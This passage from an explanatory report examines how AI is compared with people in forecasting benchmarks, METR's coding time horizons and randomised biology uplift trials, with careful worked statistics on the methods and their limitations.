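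For market questions, AI systems on the main leaderboard receive a very strong hint, the crowd's forecast, which is usually about ten days old when their own forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 was the best language model on the leaderboard in autumn 2025. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd forecasts it received, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the same number. The institute keeps a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive the crowd's forecast.

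New models answer new questions, so the institute has to adjust scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 70%, a forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so the forecaster beat the market. If the event didn't happen, the score is 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15.

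Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster, using the overlaps between the questions they answered. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.05 in 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.06 on later questions. The method would put the new model ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01, although the two never answered the same question. Each link through a shared forecaster adds uncertainty, and the result is biased if the old model did relatively better on one set of questions than on the other.

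### The parity finding and Good Judgment's reply

In autumn 2025 superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. The one-sided P values for the hypothesis of equal accuracy were 0.41 for the top system (from the company Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement, because dataset questions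 reward looking up large amounts of data.

These P values don't show that AI forecasters and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical method for comparing AI with them becomes less reliable over time, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

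Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and owns the trademark "Superforecaster", disputed the finding. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and the company cites research in which teams outperformed individuals. If that research applies here, the benchmark underestimates how well superforecasters perform in their usual work.

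The company mainly objects that the two sides answered different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that there is "no overlap" between the newer models' questions and the superforecasters'. He calls for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and says no AI company has accepted the invitation.

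Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether AI beats superforecasters, but the institute's documents support its account of the design. Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still better is thinner. It reports that it hasn't found language models to equal them in client work, but says the sample is small. It also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest rate decisions. Superforecasters, it says, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test went back to November 2024, and the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered few of them.

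Another feature of ForecastBench favours the humans. Their score belongs to the median forecast of a group, and a group's combined forecast is usually better than a typical member's. For an average, the benefit on each question is exact:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. Using the median forecast doesn't reduce the error by exactly the variance, but it usually brings a similar benefit.

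If superforecasters typically differed by ten percentage points, combining their forecasts would improve their score by about 0.01, half of GPT-4.5's deficit. A single model that matches their median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone. This matters less for Cassi's system, which itself combines several models.

### What copying the market price would score

Good Judgment also asked whether the top systems were really forecasting or mostly repeating market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's published data to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. The benchmark reports an index,

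(1 − √[adjusted score + average difficulty]) × 100,

on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The table gives the index for market questions in August 2026.

| | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
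| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised ordinary models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even higher by copying it. A reader who saw only that a model scored 68 might think it was very skilled at forecasting, even though it had made the forecast it was given slightly worse.

Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

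The institute's account confirms that forecasters on the main leaderboard receive the market price and that the market's error sets the difficulty, which are the facts this analysis is based on. The figure of 442 comes from Dominus's calculations and doesn't appear in the institute's account.

The figure also needs a correction. Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so an entry that copied the price it was shown could be among the 442. The 527 entries probably also include runs in which ForecastBench withheld the price. By a fairer count, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying the older price would have, though this makes no allowance for chance.

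Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a clear win over the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the newer price's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Each difference is significant if tested alone (P = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human comparison group. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, so its score may owe more to luck.

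Copying the market price can't by itself explain either result, because a forecaster who only copied it would not beat the market. But both the AI and the superforecasters started from that price, and the superforecasters sometimes mentioned it in their written reasons. A shared starting point makes scores more similar, so any real difference in skill is harder to detect.

Dominus also checked whether the different questions had made the comparison unfair. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could make whoever answered it look better. Adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The adjustment doesn't account for other differences between 2024 and 2026, and the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions.

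Comparing index figures from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty in the formula rose as new questions resolved. Their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. Comparing their April figure with an AI's August figure would make the AI look almost five points worse than it should.

### Metaculus's contests on shared questions

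Metaculus has run the kind of contest that Hatch asks for, though with different experts. Its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the site, answer the same questions as AI bots. In spring 2026, ten Pros and 173 bots took part, and 99 questions counted towards the comparison. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

Metaculus compares a team of Pro forecasters with a team of the ten best bots and combines each team's forecasts by the same method. It chooses the bots by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer, so a bot that was chosen because it was lucky gets no advantage in the comparison.

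On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 means that the two teams are level, and a score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome 1.22 times the probability that the bots did.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
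| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a P value of 0.935 for the summer score, which I used to calculate the last interval. The Pros have been ahead in all six tournaments, but in 2026 their lead was small enough to be due to chance. Good Judgment's reply in July quoted Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had led every tournament "by a large margin", which isn't true of either 2026 tournament.

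The choice of bots affects the result as much as the choice of people. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament would have scored −12.08, which looks like a clear human win. Individually, four of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring. Wilson's main comparison is the best guide to how the strongest AI systems do against a team of experts.

In the spring tournament, Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so they may have had slightly fresher news. The questions resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence about long-range forecasting.

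Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog post that started the July debate, reports that people took the first two places in the spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. The contest has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on who places highly.

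Hatch points out that Metaculus Pros aren't Good Judgment superforecasters, so even a tie with the Pros wouldn't settle how AI compares with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which should give people and current AI systems some questions in common. It had published no results from that round by early December.

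## Measuring coding ability by human working time

METR, the AI evaluation organisation, measures a coding task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, and an AI system's ability by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. People's times therefore set the scale, whereas forecasting tests score people and AI on the same scale. Anything that slows the people down makes the tasks count as longer, so the AI looks more capable.

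### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In early 2026 its suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds, 157 are from the HCAST collection and take a person between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are day-long AI research problems from RE-Bench.

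METR pays people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average is 2.3 hours, because it gives more weight to the slowest attempt. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would increase the task times by about 25%.

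An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50% whatever β is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Solving for the task length at any other success rate *p* gives

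horizon at success rate *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The system would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take little more than an hour. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

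The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

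The estimates are also imprecise, especially for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

### Why the human times may be too long

The people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, but they are new to the code. On a few issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), cites this as evidence that METR's human times, and therefore its AI horizons, are inflated. An AI with a five-hour horizon measured against the contractors would have a horizon of between 17 minutes and an hour measured against people 5 to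 18 times as fast.

That correction is probably too large for the whole suite. Maintainers have a big advantage on their own code because they already know it well, whereas METR designed the suite's tasks to need little background knowledge. METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Contractors are a fair comparison group for claims about those workers, but not for claims about a company's experienced staff.

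Some of the recorded time has little to do with how hard the task is. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking things up to refresh their memory. If someone spends five minutes on instructions and five minutes on the work itself, the task is recorded as taking ten minutes, which is double the working time. The same five minutes of instructions would add only 2% to a four-hour task.

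The effect of pay is harder to judge. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour. People who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work and that most people had little chance of the speed bonus. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR thinks the scheme instead pushes times towards the shortest that people can manage.

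Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is four hours. Working an hour longer earns another $80, while finishing first earns another $320. Saving an hour therefore pays if it raises the chance of finishing first by more than 25 percentage points. That could easily be true for a fast worker competing with two others, but not for someone who expects to come last. METR could find out whether the hourly rate slows people down more than the bonus speeds them up by paying a randomly chosen group a fixed fee instead.

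### When errors change the trend as well as the level

Witkin also objects to how METR recruited the people it timed and to how few there were. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that such a small and unusual sample can't show how long software engineers in general would take.

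METR gave no comment before Witkin's article appeared in the online publication Transformer, but Kwa has replied to similar criticisms, mainly by arguing that the growth rate matters more than the exact horizon of any model. The original study found that horizons doubled about every seven months. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

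The doubling time changes only if the error depends on task length. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of a few seconds but ten times too long for tasks of a day. If the true horizon grew 10,000-fold, the measured one would grow 100,000-fold, which is 16.6 doublings instead of 13.3. A measured doubling time of seven months would then mean a true one of almost nine. Kwa also says that such errors matter little when task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

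Errors in the human times matter more for recent growth, which covers a narrower range of task lengths. If measured horizons rise from one hour to 16 over 16 months, they double every four months. But if the 16-hour tasks would actually take eight hours, there were only three doublings, one every 5.3 months. Witkin expects such errors because people with the right expertise might do long tasks much faster but could save little time on very short ones. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, and Kwa passes on a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in METR's estimates could make the acceleration seen in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

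Time spent on instructions has the opposite effect on the trend. It makes short tasks look longer than they are, so progress from short tasks to long ones looks slower.

METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other domains, but Witkin doesn't accept this as independent support. In a comment at Transformer, he says that many of the human working times in those domains are annotators' guesses and that AI companies train heavily for all of the tests. Horizon lengths do vary by domain, and Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

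### Failed attempts and human reliability

METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter and so makes AI look worse. If two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after eight, METR would record 2.4 hours, the geometric mean of two and three. But the third person would have needed more than eight hours. Counting that attempt as exactly eight gives 3.6 hours, so the task takes at least 48% longer than METR's figure. Kwa accepts that failures could be used this way but says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

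*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis and found that counting failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours.

The re-analysis also included uncertainty in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out. This widened the intervals around the AI horizons by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out when METR fits a curve to all of them. Witkin had said that this uncertainty would be enormous, and it may be for a single task.

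Errors that affect every task in the same direction don't cancel. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the hard tasks would look too short and AI progress would look too slow.

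Leaving out people's failed attempts also hides how often they fail. A 50% horizon compares an AI that fails half the time with people who all succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

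The faster figure is fragile because, if human and AI success rates fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small change in either curve can greatly shift the point where they cross. Failures unrelated to the task would also make people look less reliable than they are at work.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

When nobody has completed a task, METR estimates how long it would take. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with human times, which leaves 66 of the 162 tasks (41%) with estimates.

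In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR compared estimates of task length with human times on tasks that had both. He found that 80% of the estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three.

Even if the errors in METR's task lengths are random, they probably inflate the time horizons of the best models. Some tasks count as the longest in the suite only because METR overestimated their length, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry's rough correction reduces the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

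The estimates mattered less when AI was weaker. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* found that they had surprisingly little effect on the original results. One suggested reason was that most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any AI, so it hardly mattered whether METR recorded them as 10 hours or 20. By March 2026, most long tasks were no longer too hard. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours.

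The table shows how much several changes to METR's analysis would affect the 50% horizon. These effects can't be added together because they overlap and come from tests on different models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| Use ordinary averages of human times | About 25% longer |
| Correct for random errors in human times | About 30% shorter for the best models (range 0–60%) |
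| Treat tasks over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leave out tasks METR has published | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |

The last row is only a partial check on whether models had seen the tasks in training, because Barry removed only the tasks that METR had published with their solutions, about 15% of the suite. Witkin estimates that models could have seen almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original study, because the problem or its solution was online.

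### What the fitted curve assumes

An AI system can get a lower horizon by doing better on easy tasks. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing its occasional failures on very easy tasks made the curve steeper, which lowered its predicted success on long tasks.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability together. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

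Tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason difficulty was flat in that range is that people spend time reading instructions, which makes short tasks look longer without making them harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this, because they take METR's human times as given.

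Their two models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did on all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI has improved at these tasks, even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

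This measure is a weaker guide to future progress. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models that match past data equally well but give very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the current ones.

### RE-Bench and the choice of time budget

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same amount of time on open-ended AI research problems, such as making a program run faster, and compared their scores. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored higher than the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time and were narrowly ahead at eight hours. Either result alone would have been misleading about who was better at AI research.

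Models have improved greatly since then. The time-horizon suite includes five RE-Bench tasks and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Barry reports that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on three of them and 86% of attempts on a fourth. Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts on each of those four.

Leaving out published tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because it removes these few tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its scores may be genuine. Even so, the drop shows how much a model's horizon can depend on a handful of tasks.

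### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and in May it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

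Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Three people working 40 hours each at METR's earlier rates would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses, and some might fail the task. In the earlier suite, METR had already estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks instead of measuring them. The more the new suite relies on estimates, the more the newest models' time horizons depend on guesses.

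METR also tested the models on tasks that depend on judgment, and they did worse than at coding. According to Newsroom America, the models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America was summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, so METR's own assessment may be less harsh. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks that software can grade therefore doesn't establish that a model can choose a good research direction.

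### Code that passes tests but not review

Most coding benchmarks score code by running automated tests on it. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also cites a METR figure of about half. At that rate, a model that passed the tests on 80% of problems might produce acceptable code for only 40%.

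Maintainers also reject human code that passes the tests, so accepting only half of the AI changes that pass wouldn't mean that AI is half as good as human programmers. If they would accept 70 of 100 human changes that pass the tests and 50 of 100 AI ones, the AI's acceptance rate would be 71% of the human rate. A fair comparison would mix human and AI changes, hide who wrote them, and let both sides revise their code after the first review. Tests can also reject good code, for example because it words an error message differently from what the test expects.

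METR's time horizons avoid part of this problem because the people METR timed only had to pass the same automatic scoring as the AI. But Kwa points out that AI companies train models on tasks that software can grade. Models may therefore be better at passing tests than at the rest of a programmer's job. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

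METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR scored them on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or serious consequences for a single mistake. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones still struggle with some office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

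Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's own tests, so the ratios reflect any error in that inference as well as the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Neither kind of horizon measures how much time AI saves a programmer. That requires timing programmers with and without AI.

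## Uplift studies of people with and without AI

An uplift study compares people who have AI assistance with people who don't, usually after assigning them to groups at random. The difference between the groups' results, called uplift, is how much the AI helps its users. An AI can beat experts on a test and still help its users little, because they may not notice its mistakes or could have found the same answers with a search engine.

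The measured uplift depends on what the control group, the people without AI, may use. Suppose 50% of novices can finish a task with AI, 10% with only a textbook, 35% with a search engine, and 45% with a search engine that shows AI-written summaries. The uplift is then 40, 15 or 5 percentage points. The 40-point figure exaggerates what AI adds for anyone with internet access. The 5-point figure is right for someone who already gets AI summaries and is deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, but it leaves out most of what AI has added to ordinary searching.

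### Designing the control group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines increasingly include AI, and that people in a control group may use a commercial chatbot after hours or hear about the task from people in the other group. Some people in the AI group may also hardly use the AI. If AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, then

measured uplift = true uplift × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI).

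If the true uplift is 20 points, and 90% of the AI group and 15% of the control group use AI, the study will measure an uplift of 15 points.

Motivation can bias the result in either direction. Participants know which group they are in, because nobody can make a convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those who hoped for AI but didn't get it may try less hard, which inflates the measured uplift. A bonus for success encourages everyone to persist, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

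If only the AI group gets a training course, the study measures the combined effect of the course and the AI. Researchers can avoid this by training all participants before assigning them to groups.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology experiments. It compares AI with experts rather than comparing people with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2%, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities.

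The low average partly reflects the scoring. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The same rule applied to o3, so it doesn't explain o3's lead.

The result is good evidence that o3 could answer these questions better than most virologists working without AI. It can't show what a person would gain from using o3, because nobody in the test used it.

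### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, measured that gain in a real laboratory in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work alone on low-risk tasks that model the making of a virus. All of them could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the usual safety filters.

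The researchers took unusual care over the control group. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on its devices and network, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Everyone had four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. In a final survey, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

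The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (a warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (an extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the last row is 0.759, from a one-sided test for a benefit from AI. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). Excluding dropouts can bias a trial, but here the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12.

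Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who fail an early step can't complete the later ones, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. AI therefore probably helped these novices make progress, even though it didn't detectably help them finish the tasks.

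### How many people a trial needs

Four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people each group needs is roughly

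*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, that is 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per group. A one-sided test like the trial's would need about 250. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 320 to about 540.

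The Active Site study had about 76 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that this gave it a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have made 75 people per group enough. Other forecasters also overestimated the completion rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known. The median forecasts across those surveyed were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

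After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

### Large gains on written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer and found much larger gains. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. The control group could search the web but had to use a Google setting that hides AI summaries.

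With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. The abstract says that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its starting level. The two figures are close because both accuracy rates are low. If accuracy had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, or only 1.6 times the starting level.

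AI didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers think the uplift disappeared because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group didn't have to find it, although they also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, having the paper helped the control group about as much as having several of the best AI models helped the other group.

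Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. This supports the claim that novices with AI can answer such questions better than experts working quickly without it. To show that AI erases the advantage of expertise, a study would also need a group of experts with AI and as much time as the novices.

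The result also doesn't show that the novices had acquired expert skill. On most of the sets, the best AI model scored higher alone than the novices did with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. A novice could have done better by copying the model's answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found those questions posted online, so the exception may not be real.

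Copying is also a likely reason the gains were so much larger than in Active Site's trial, which used models from the same period. A novice can submit a correct AI answer on a written test without doing anything more, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the steps it describes.

### Studies with an easy task or no second control

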